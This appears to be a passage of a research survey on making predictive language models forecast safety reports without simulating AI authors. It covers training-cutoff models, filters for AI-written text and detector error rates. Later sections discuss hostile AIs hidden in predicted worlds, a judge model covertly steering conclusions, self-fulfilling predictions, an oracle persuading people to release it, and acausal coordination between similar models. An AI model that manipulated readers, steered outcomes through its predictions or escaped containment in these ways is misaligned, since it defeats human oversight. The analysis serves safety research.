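In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe Ranke-4B as a tool for reconstructing how people in the past reasoned. They argue that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement can't forget the Second World War. They also report a colleague's warning that such a model reflects whose writings survived and which of those writings archives chose to scan. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) extends the method to Polish, using 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

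Finance researchers use much later cutoffs because they want to test trading strategies with models that haven't seen the outcomes. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. An earlier series, TiMaGPT, has twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on news and on Wikipedia pages as they stood at the time.

Researchers can use these yearly families to measure how much later information improves a prediction. *DatedGPT* (2026) had models choose investments based on news headlines. For each year, it compared a model whose training text ended the year before with the newest model in the same family, which was also trained on text from after the headlines. Among versions that follow instructions, the newest DatedGPT earned an average return about a sixth higher than the earlier models, and the newest PIT-4B, a similar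 model, about a tenth higher. ChronoGPT showed no gain, which *DatedGPT* attributes to ChronoGPT's weak overall performance. Some of the advantage may have come from better general knowledge instead of remembered outcomes, but a user who tested only the newest models would probably have overestimated their skill.

How much ability these models lose depends on the task. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) claims to enforce a cutoff "without compromising performance". Its main test is predicting returns from financial news, and it notes that the later steps of the prediction can adapt to a model's poorer grasp of language. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT, says that a cutoff necessarily limits performance compared with today's models. The second statement applies better to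 the running request, because no later step can repair a badly reasoned report.

Each new cutoff also requires its own dated text and its own training run, which *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) counts as a drawback of the method. A user who finds that 2018 was the wrong cutoff has to train another model instead of changing the date in a prompt.

### Teaching talkie to chat

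A base model only continues text. To make talkie answer questions, Levine and colleagues needed examples of good answers, but ordinary collections of examples would have taught it modern facts and manners. They started with old books that have a regular structure, including etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and turned their entries into questions and answers.

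This wasn't enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so the developers used two modern models. First, talkie answered many invented requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the developers trained talkie to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. Sonnet's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last stage, the developers trained talkie further on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

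A judge can change how a model writes without writing any text itself. Suppose that 10 per cent of talkie's answers are numbered lists, and that the judge prefers a list to ordinary prose three times out of four. If each round of training teaches the model to produce lists as often as they appear among the winning answers, their share grows to 14.5 per cent after one round and about 95 per cent after ten. Something like this happened to the earlier version of talkie, which answered in lists after this training.

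The same process could select conclusions as well as style. If the judge slightly preferred reports that recommend a certain safety method, the model would learn to recommend it more often than people of the period would have. A model trained this way no longer gives only its best guess at what human authors would write, and a hostile AI acting as the judge could influence every report without appearing in the training text. Nothing suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its position to mislead anyone. In *Introducing talkie*, his own note on the release, Willison (2026) makes the related point about copyright that the base model learned only from old text but the chat version isn't entirely pure.

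The history test scores don't show whether the modern models also added later facts. Talkie's loose score on later events rose from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent during this training, but its score on earlier events rose from 8.8 to 53.3 per cent. The training may simply have made talkie better at giving facts it already had. TypewriterLM's scores also rose, although its training answers used only old text.

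Luo and colleagues took much stricter precautions with those answers. Each answer could contain only words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the" and "this", and a program discarded any that broke the rule. They trained one version of TypewriterLM on about 1,000 examples and another on 287,860. GPT-4o-mini compared the first version's answers with those of GPT-1900, which had learned from answers freely written by a modern AI, and chose TypewriterLM's 46.5 per cent of the time. So the precautions made the answers only a little worse, at least compared with those of a weak competitor.

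Even so, modern AI had some influence. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the smaller set, and a language model chose which answers were good enough to keep. For the larger set, the researchers trained TypewriterLM's own base model to write the questions, but a language model still filtered the results. Levine and colleagues hope to eventually use vintage models as judges too.

The simplest solution for the running request is to skip this training. The proposal only needs a model that can continue a title page, which a base model can do, and developers can release the base model before any modern model has judged its answers.

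### Can an old model reach a later discovery?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on data up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest targets for talkie, including Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent behind the photocopier. They don't report trying any of them.

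Researchers tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python programs. The models were given several working programs as examples and then 100 attempts at each new problem, with one correct attempt counting as a success. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

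In the best example, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoding function. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts, talkie could also have changed that one character by luck.

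Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tested whether models about the size of GPT-2 could make a smaller discovery by working out the idea of zero from a simple form of arithmetic without it. None could, but they improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples. Models that had first learned from ordinary language needed about half as many. Prior knowledge therefore made the new idea easier to learn but wasn't enough to produce it.

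A modern model can appear to do better because it has read the history of science. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of theories, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies and Lorentz's older theory of the aether, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names. When the researchers replaced the names, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. It scored 100 per cent on the relativity pair with or without the real names, apparently because it could recognise the formula.

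Memory may not explain the whole difference. The researchers invented two of the five pairs, so their history couldn't have been in the model's training data, but names still raised its score on those pairs from 25 to 83 per cent. The names may also give useful hints. A vintage model could help separate the two explanations, since it would have the vocabulary of the period without any record of who turned out to be right.

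Such a test needs extremely clean data, because one misdated physics textbook could reveal the answer. Luo and colleagues name Hassabis's question as a case where leaks would be especially damaging.

Failing the test also wouldn't show that a model is a poor predictor. If well-informed physicists in 1911 would have given a theory like Einstein's a 1 per cent chance of appearing by 1915, an accurate predictor should produce one in about 1 per cent of its attempts. A fairer test would compare the probability the model gives to Einstein's equations with the probability it gives to other equations that physicists might have tried. This would show whether the model can tell a promising idea from a poor one. The running request also depends on that ability.

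### Why the cutoff makes an AI author unlikely

Humans wrote every outstanding report in text from before 1931, so a model trained only on this text has almost no reason to suspect a hidden AI behind an excellent report. According to Duvenaud, Talkie doesn't even have the concept of a language model. For predictions set close to the cutoff, training only on earlier text protects against this suspicion much better than putting a date in a modern model's prompt.

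If text from after the cutoff leaks into the training data, it weakens this protection less than it would a test of forecasting. A stray fact about the United Nations would ruin an experiment on predicting world politics, but it gives the model no reason to predict an AI author. The dangerous leaks are modern documents about AI or written by an AI.

A very capable vintage model might still work out that its data were compiled after its cutoff. The scanners and the people who chose which books to scan shaped the data, as did the writers of the period. No human typesetter would make mistakes like "Emerald Cit4", and thousands of them would suggest that a machine had read the pages. Talkie is nowhere near making this inference. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that it doesn't seem able to work out its own cutoff. But a model that could write the report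 might be able to make the inference.

### 1930, 2000 or late 2022

The right cutoff depends on the user's question. The assessments of the 2000 and 2022 cutoffs in this table are based mostly on general knowledge, because none of these projects has built a large model with either one.

| Cutoff | Text available | Ability lost | What the text says about AI | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1930 | Perhaps over a trillion tokens, mostly scanned | Very large, including everything about digital computers | Stories about thinking machines and artificial people | 96 |
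| End of 2000 | Seventy more years of print, much of it in copyright, and the early web | Large, including modern machine learning | Chess computers, and films and essays about machines taking over | 26 |
| Late 2022 | Trillions of tokens, mostly from the web | Small in general ability, but four years of research are missing | Capable language models and detailed arguments about hostile AI | 4 |

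Moving the cutoff from 1930 to 2000 adds less usable text than it may seem to, because copyright covers most books from those seventy years. The finance models used only about 100 billion tokens for each cutoff, less than half as much as talkie. The added text matters more for its content than its quantity, since it covers the whole history of computing up to 2000.

By contrast, a model trained on text up to late 2022 would be capable, and AIs would have written few of its training documents. But the data would include the July and September 2022 posts that describe this proposal, so the model could infer what a user is likely to ask for. Ending the data in 2019 would exclude these posts and the 2020 discussion of "GPT-N", but the model would have to predict three more years of history.

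### The long way forward from an early cutoff

A model trained on text up to 1930 has to predict 96 years of history before it can describe today's AI systems. When somebody asked talkie about 2026, it described a Europe with a billion inhabitants and steamships that take ten days to connect London and New York. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days.

That answer sounds older than 1930, probably because much of talkie's training text is older. A model trained mostly on text from earlier decades may write from the point of view of those decades, whatever its cutoff. In the *Chronologic* tests described earlier, the estimated dates of talkie's writing were off by an average of 30 years.

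Talkie's forecasts also vary from one question to the next. One person got the answer that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and another got the answer that a world war would begin in 1936. Single answers reveal little about the probability the model assigned to a war.

A better model would avoid some of these mistakes, but it might also predict AI. Even if the baseline probability of a hidden AI at the cutoff is close to zero, somebody could build one in the many years that follow. Suppose a model trained on data up to 1930 gives a hostile AI a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in each later year. The total chance by 2026 is then about 9 per cent. With a cutoff of 2000 and a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent, the total is about 12 per cent. With a cutoff in late 2022, even a yearly chance of 1 per cent adds up to only about 4 per cent, because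 there are so few years to predict. These rates are invented, and the later models might give much higher ones, but they show why the earliest cutoff isn't necessarily the safest for a report about the present.

The subject of the report makes an early cutoff even riskier, because people are more likely to study how to make AI systems safe if such systems exist. Suppose a model trained on data up to 2000 assigns a 10 per cent chance to powerful AI existing by 2026. It also assigns a 60 per cent chance to a serious field of AI safety existing if there is powerful AI, and a 5 per cent chance if there isn't. A title page from such a field then raises the chance of powerful AI from 10 to 57 per cent, before the user specifies the report's quality. In data up to 2019, the field already exists, so the title page is hardly any evidence of powerful AI.

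The user could avoid the long prediction by describing today's systems to an old model and asking how researchers of its own time would comment on them. Luo and colleagues suggest a similar method for historical research, showing a vintage model "future" events to see how it responds. But a 1930 model would probably mistake a description of language models for fiction. It also writes Python clumsily, which suggests that it would learn little from a few pages about a technology it had never encountered.

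The late 2010s therefore look like a better cutoff for the running request than 1930 or 2000. A model with data up to 2019 would have to predict about seven years to reach the present, or the user could ask for a report from 2021 and accept that it won't mention current systems. Such a model could be more capable than GPT-2 XL, because developers now have better methods and far more computing power than its makers had in 2019. Instead of using a cutoff, developers could also keep the recent text and try to remove whatever AIs wrote.

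## Keeping recent text and removing what AIs wrote

An early cutoff discards everything people have written since. To keep that work, Hubinger and colleagues consider training the model on text of any date but removing whatever AIs wrote. The data would still discuss AIs at length, so the model would learn that they exist. But if it never saw a passage by one, it might also learn that the process that collects its data leaves out text by AIs. If it were then asked for an outstanding report, it would predict a human author, even if it estimated that many AIs could have written the same thing.

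Developers could also remove text about AI, whoever wrote it, so that the model treats a world without powerful AI as normal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest something like this for any condition to which the model would assign a low probability. Removing text that contradicts the condition imposes it through the training data, so developers don't have to impose it through the prompt.

| | Removing text by AIs | Removing text about AI |
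|---|---|---|
| A reporter's story about chatbots | Stays | Goes |
| A chatbot's recipe for soup | Goes | Stays |
| What the model should learn | AIs exist, but none of them wrote the text it predicts | Powerful AIs are not part of the world |

The running request is for a report about AI, so removing text about AI would remove relevant material. Removing text written by AIs suits the request better because it keeps human safety research, but only if developers can find the AI-written text.

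### How much of the web AIs write

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI had written or edited. Among pages only in English, the share was 32.8 per cent. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

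*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors but found signs of AI in only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. Two differences in method might explain most of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42 per cent of pages, and they adjusted for AI text that the detector misses. If the short pages contained no AI text and the detector caught 72.5 per cent of the AI text on the other pages, their estimate would fall from 32.8 per cent to about 14 per cent.

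New text contains more AI writing than the web as a whole, which still has many old pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had written all or part of about 35 per cent of newly published websites by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

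The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, which classed about half of new English articles as mostly AI-generated. That share has hardly changed since early 2025, and Graphite suspects that publishers stopped increasing it because AI-generated articles do badly in search results. But articles are only one kind of page, and the share across the whole web could keep rising as new pages accumulate and other kinds of site start using AI.

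AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up 29.5 per cent of pages on .com addresses but about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov addresses. Developers could therefore reduce the amount of AI text in their data, even before filtering, by taking more from universities and governments.

### How much of science AIs help to write

The running request asks for a research report, so scientific papers matter more than shop pages. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched 1.2 million papers for 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. They extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how often people would have used it without AI.

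For example, the trend implied that 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word "these", but 50 per cent did. If *h* is the expected share and *q* the actual one, then

share of papers with AI assistance ≥ (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*),

which gives at least 25 per cent. This is a minimum because it assumes that every assisted abstract contains the word. Counting papers that contain any of a larger group of words can give a higher minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues took the highest one that was statistically stable as their estimate, which was 89 per cent of full papers in December 2025.

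Astronomy seems to have followed a similar path. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates the share at 20 per cent for 2024, 54 per cent for 2025 and 87 per cent for the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure could be up to 26 points higher, depending on how often astronomers would have used the telltale words anyway.

These estimates are far above earlier ones. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) puts the share for 2024 at around 10 per cent, while Holzwarth and colleagues put it at 52 per cent for full biomedical papers. They argue that many older studies took the rise in a word's use as the estimate, which would give 17 per cent instead of 25 in the example above. Surveys support the higher figures. In one from mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of researchers said they used AI to help them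 write. The choice of method still makes a large difference. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gets 26.9 per cent with one method and 18.8 per cent with another for abstracts from the same year.

However, a researcher who has an AI correct a paper's grammar is still the source of its conclusions. Much AI use may be of this kind, because Holzwarth and colleagues estimate it at 37 per cent for 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72 per cent for papers from elsewhere. They also found more AI use in discussion sections than in descriptions of methods, so some authors may be getting help with their arguments as well as their English.

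Developers would have to decide how much AI assistance makes a paper count as AI-written. Removing every assisted paper would discard almost nine in ten biomedical papers from the end of 2025. But if developers kept them all, the model would learn to predict researchers who work with AIs, and it would be hard to tell how much of a predicted report came from the researcher.

### How often detectors are wrong

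The results in this table come from tests on very different kinds of text.

| Detector | Text | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, commercial version | Web articles | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero | Web articles | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Open Pangram | English-only web pages (human) and test collections (AI) | 4.5% | 27.5% |
| Open Pangram | Test collection in other languages | – | 63.7% |

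The first two rows come from Graphite, which had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write whole articles from summaries. Nobody edited the articles, so they were probably easy to detect. The other rows come from Visokay and colleagues, who set the open version of Pangram to flag 1 per cent of human text in a test collection. On real English pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 per cent.

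Detectors do much worse on edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after an AI had lightly edited human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of them and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. The detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent of the abstracts that an AI had rewritten and "humanising" software had then disguised. A filter using these detectors could therefore remove a researcher's own work because an AI had corrected its grammar, and keep AI-written text that had been disguised.

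Even human editing affects detectors' scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, and found that the edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1 per cent of human documents, then tested them on paraphrased versions. One flagged 20 per cent of these, while several others flagged 3 per cent or less.

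Using two detectors catches more AI text than using one, but the gain is limited because their misses overlap. On one collection of AI text, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and Binoculars, a detector that works differently, each missed slightly more than a quarter. The measured correlation between their misses implies that the two together would miss about 13 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent if their misses were independent.

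### Why a small remainder matters

Suppose AIs wrote 300 of every 1,000 documents, and a filter removes 95 per cent of these but also wrongly removes 1 per cent of the human ones. This leaves 15 AI documents and 693 human ones, so AIs wrote about 2 per cent of the remaining documents. With the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text, that share would be about 11 per cent.

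Even at two per cent, the better filter would leave 15 million documents by AIs in a collection of a billion. A model that followed the rule "never predict an AI" would give too little probability to the words in these documents, and training would correct it each time. A model that had learned "AI authors are rare" would do better. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that if any AI text gets through, the model is very unlikely to learn never to predict an AI.

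The filter still divides the odds of an AI author by about 20, because it keeps 5 per cent of AI documents and 99 per cent of human ones. For an ordinary document, the odds fall from 3:7 to about 1:46, which may be good enough.

Filtering out AI-written text may not be enough when a user asks for an outstanding report. In the earlier example, one AI report in ten was outstanding, compared with one human report in ten thousand. If AIs write 30 per cent of documents, the odds that an outstanding report came from an AI are about 430 to 1 before filtering and 22 to 1 afterwards. The user would still almost certainly get a prediction of what an AI would write.

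Filters are also likely to miss the AI writing that most resembles good human writing. If a filter caught only half of the outstanding AI reports, the odds would still be more than 200 to 1. The remaining AI authors would mostly be ones that pass for human, which a user would find hardest to recognise in the output.

Choosing sources carefully would reduce the AI-written text that remains after filtering. If AIs wrote 6 per cent of a collection, as they did on .edu pages, the same filter would leave about 0.3 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues describe a stricter standard, under which developers keep recent text only if they know people wrote it. This would be safer than keeping everything a detector doesn't flag, but it would leave much less text.

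### Experiments on text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing how much a model reads about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of words and phrases to remove documents that discussed AI or negatively portrayed intelligent non-humans such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. This removed 9.3 per cent of the main training text, which they replaced with more of the remaining documents. The other two models got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's case and well in the other's.

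The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with a choice of two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The questions were in two sets, and the invented documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
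|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose badly less often, and adding examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect. Adding examples of bad behaviour had little effect, and none on situations the documents didn't cover. A model choosing at random would choose badly 50 per cent of the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent may reflect confusion as much as a belief that AIs behave badly. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, although they averaged its answers over eight versions of the prompt.

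Some of the benefit remained after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. When a prompt also told the assistants to behave well, the ordinary assistant chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. Across seven tests of general ability, adding good examples lowered the average score from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47 per cent, while removing text about AI lowered it by only one percentage point.

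These experiments measure how a model expects an AI to behave, not how often it expects an AI to be the author. Making the predicted AIs more trustworthy would reduce the risk even if AI authors stayed just as likely, as with the trusted method suggested earlier as a backstop. But the questions from Tice and colleagues are weak evidence of how trustworthy an AI author would be, because choosing the better of two listed actions is much easier than writing an honest report.

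Removing text about AI might also make the model less likely to predict an AI author, since it would have learned less about AI. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it would be easy to test because Tice and colleagues have released their models. A researcher could give the ordinary and filtered models the same title page and compare their answers to the authorship question described earlier. However, models of this size may have learned too little about good research for the result to apply to a predictor that could write the report.

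The most effective treatment in the study also conflicts with removing AI-written text. AIs, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote nearly 15 million invented documents for the experiments. Training on them may teach a model that AIs behave well, but it also gives the model many examples of text written by AIs. The researchers got most of the benefit for the base model by adding about a tenth as much invented text late in training. That is still hundreds of thousands of documents, a lot for people to write.

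### When the model learns the filter

Hubinger and colleagues warn that removing inconvenient information works only if the model doesn't start predicting the filtering process. If developers removed every document that mentions AI, the remaining text would still describe huge new data centres, a chip company's soaring profits and teachers who no longer set essays as homework. A capable model might infer that powerful AIs exist and that someone deleted the references to them. If asked for a report from 2028, it would then predict one from a world full of AIs, with every mention of them removed.

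When developers remove AI-written text, they want the model to learn that no AI output passes through the filter. The model may instead learn what the filter actually removes. If a detector mainly catches overused words and a certain rhythm, the surviving text fits the rule "no author writes in that style" as well as it fits "no author is an AI". A model that learned the style rule would still predict AI authors, but less recognisable ones. Hubinger and colleagues say that nobody understands how models generalise the details of how their data was collected, so developers have no reliable way to choose which rule the model learns.

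### An AI that works through people

Even a perfect filter would remove only text that AIs wrote themselves. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wanted. A model that had learned never to predict AI output could still produce such text, because its author would be human. Hubinger and colleagues call this perhaps the most fatal objection to the method.

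A harmless version is probably already common. A researcher asks a chatbot which explanation of a result is most likely, finds the answer convincing and writes the paper without further help. No detector could find the AI's contribution, because the sentences are the researcher's own. Holzwarth and colleagues mention evidence that people have begun to pick up AI vocabulary in speech, and they may well be picking up its arguments too.

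Today's chatbots influence people mostly by answering their questions, which is very different from a hidden AI carrying out a plan. But removing AI-written text leaves the baseline probability of a hidden AI in the predicted world about the same, because the data still contain all the human reporting on how capable AIs have become. A user relying on this method would still need a condition that makes powerful AI unlikely, such as a near date and a chip shortage.

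## How AIs could still influence predictions of a world without them

An AI can influence a prediction without appearing in the predicted world. The predictor is an AI, other predictors may be making forecasts at the same time, and more powerful AIs may exist later. Whether these AIs can distort the prediction depends mostly on how the predictor reasons about its own place in the world.

### Predictions that make themselves true

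Suppose the model predicts that a 2028 safety report will recommend a certain training method. If researchers read the prediction in 2026 and adopt the method, the real 2028 report may well recommend it, partly because of the prediction.

Mathematicians call this kind of prediction a fixed point. If people respond to a prediction *p* by bringing about the outcome *f*(*p*), then a fixed point is any *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. There may be more than one fixed point. A forecast of $80 might push the price down to $80, while a forecast of $120 might push it up to $120. Either forecast would be accurate, so a predictor that accounts for how people respond to its forecasts has to choose between them on some basis other than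 accuracy.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor optimised for accuracy may favour outcomes that are stable and hard to disturb. Because living people are harder to predict than dead ones, the most predictable future is unlikely to be good.

People might refuse to act on a prediction if doing so would lead to a terrible outcome. But this would favour predictions that look good to their readers, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Some bad predictions would also come true even if everyone disliked them. For example, if investors read that a share price will fall, each is better off selling, even though as a group they would prefer the price to rise.

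All this assumes that the predictor considers the effects of its own output, and ordinary training doesn't determine whether it will. The model's predictions never changed the text it learned from, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for considering such effects. But that text also includes many discussions of how forecasts change events, and a model could learn to reason this way from them. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model might handle the circularity crudely, for example by following the loop for only a few rounds. That needn't be dangerous, but the resulting predictions would be hard to anticipate.

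In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter give a reason to expect the harmless kind of predictor. They respond to a 2008 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that whatever part of the program makes those decisions might try to take over the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part needs a model of what its decisions do. That model could cover only the calculation inside the program, or it could also include a computer on Earth and its effects on its surroundings. They argue that the part should learn the smaller model, because it explains everything the part has ever observed.

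Their reply applies better to training than to a request made after it. In training, somebody has already written the correct continuation, so nothing that happens after the prediction can affect its accuracy. But the accuracy of a prediction about 2028 depends partly on what its readers do. A model that learned to ignore its readers' reactions would keep ignoring them, which is what the user wants. However, a very capable model has to understand how readers respond to reports in order to predict 2028 at all.

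A model that planned ahead could also open its report in a way that makes the rest easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk when a user feeds the model's output back into it.

### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the influence of readers. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. For the worst case, they assumed that it is extremely intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

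Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random event decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and then people read the answer. Occasionally, the event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

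where *I* is 1 if the event hides the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. One such rule is −(F − o)². The oracle does best by giving the average value of *F* in the cases where nobody sees its answer. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when it has readers.

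Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network, the oracle, that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. For a company whose fixed amount was 6, the oracle learned to predict 6. When people read that prediction, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The oracle's error therefore went to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

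The fixed point for this company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would learn to predict 10.5, and the company would earn nearly twice as much as it would have with no prediction. The counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy in the real world to avoid this. That is worthwhile for a research report, because the user wants to know what researchers would have written without the model's help.

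However, the method needs real outcomes to score predictions against. Each time the random event hid a predicted report, researchers would have to spend two years writing the actual one. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered a question from Paul Christiano by arguing that the same idea can work without rewards, in a program that predicts a sequence. Ordinary pretraining already resembles the hidden case, because the people who wrote the text never saw the model's predictions of it.

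The user could ask the predictor about a world where nobody reads its output. But people who build a powerful predictor rarely ignore it, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model might attribute this odd behaviour to a deceptive AI that has already taken over. They prefer that the user actually commit to discarding the report if a random number generator gives a certain number, and then condition the prediction on that number having come up.

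If the generator is truly random, a hidden AI can't make the number more likely, so the number coming up is no evidence of one. But the model may doubt that the generator is random. Suppose the number comes up one time in 1,000, and the model gives a hidden AI a 1 per cent chance of rigging the generator to produce it. The condition then multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by about eleven. With a coin toss, the odds would rise by only about 1 per cent, but the user would have to throw away half of all reports unread for the promise to be genuine.

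People also couldn't ask a second model for a discarded report. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first model might foresee such a request and predict a world where people read the second model's answer, which brings back the influence of readers.

Other predictors can cause the same problem even if nobody asks for a second attempt. Suppose another company's model predicts that people will read the user's report, and investors act on that model's forecasts. What the report would have contained then affects the world even if nobody reads it. Hubinger and colleagues see no clean way to make a model ignore every such loop, so they want the predicted world to contain no powerful AI, friendly or hostile.

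Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of answers, such as yes and no, which are too brief to manipulate anybody. People do read these answers, so the answers can still be self-fulfilling. The limit also rules out a research report, and splitting the report among several oracles wouldn't solve this. Even if messages of up to 5 bits are safe, two oracles supplying 5 bits each could cooperate to produce a dangerous 10-bit message.

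### The model's own existence as evidence

Setting the prediction in the past seems to stop it from affecting its own outcome through its readers, since nothing written in 2026 can change what happened in 2021. Hubinger and colleagues note that this works only if the model doesn't treat 2021 as its own present. They also note that even a model trained only on old text can use its own existence as evidence about later history. It might also infer something from its size, its design and the amount of text it was trained on.

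Suppose developers train a model on text up to the end of 2019, and a user asks it for a report from 2023 in a world where a chip shortage began in 2020. The shortage is meant to keep AI out of the predicted world. Suppose it would prevent anyone from building a model like this one by 2026 in 95 per cent of possible histories. A model that treats its own existence as a fixed fact will predict only from the other 5 per cent, where AI was built anyway, perhaps because the shortage ended early or a secret project had all the chips it needed.

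Asking only about dates before the model's creation reduces AI influence on the predictions but doesn't eliminate it. The model may be unsure when its developers built it, and in some predicted histories they could have built it sooner. A report might then include self-fulfilling predictions designed for a world where the model already existed. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be acceptable, because a prediction that would fulfil itself in that world might have no effect in the real one. It would still be dangerous if the model found predictions that fulfilled themselves in almost any world.

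A predictor can avoid this mistake, because it can predict a world without believing it is in that world. The danger comes from a model that uses everything it has inferred about itself as evidence about the world it describes.

### Predictors that answer alike

Two calculators of the same make give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. A predictor may likewise conclude that models with similar training will predict whatever it predicts.

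Ten companies might ask nearly identical models which safety method researchers will favour in 2028. One prediction might have little effect, but a model that predicts the other nine will give the same answer can select its answer as if it determined all ten. If the companies act on these predictions, almost any method the models name could become the favourite. Philosophers call this influence acausal because it works through the models' similarity instead of cause and effect.

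The same reasoning could affect a prediction about a world where the model itself doesn't exist, as long as that world contains similar models. Hubinger and colleagues give this as another reason to exclude every powerful AI, not just the predictor.

Ideally, a predictor would never consider how its predictions affect their own chances of coming true, a property Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. A model that considered only cause and effect would ignore its similarity to other models, though it might still consider its effects on readers. Under a stricter rule they mention, lonely causal decision theory, it would also ignore its direct effects on what others do. But they think it would be extremely difficult to control which rule a model learns, and they aren't sure that a predictor follows any such rule.

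### Messages from a later AI

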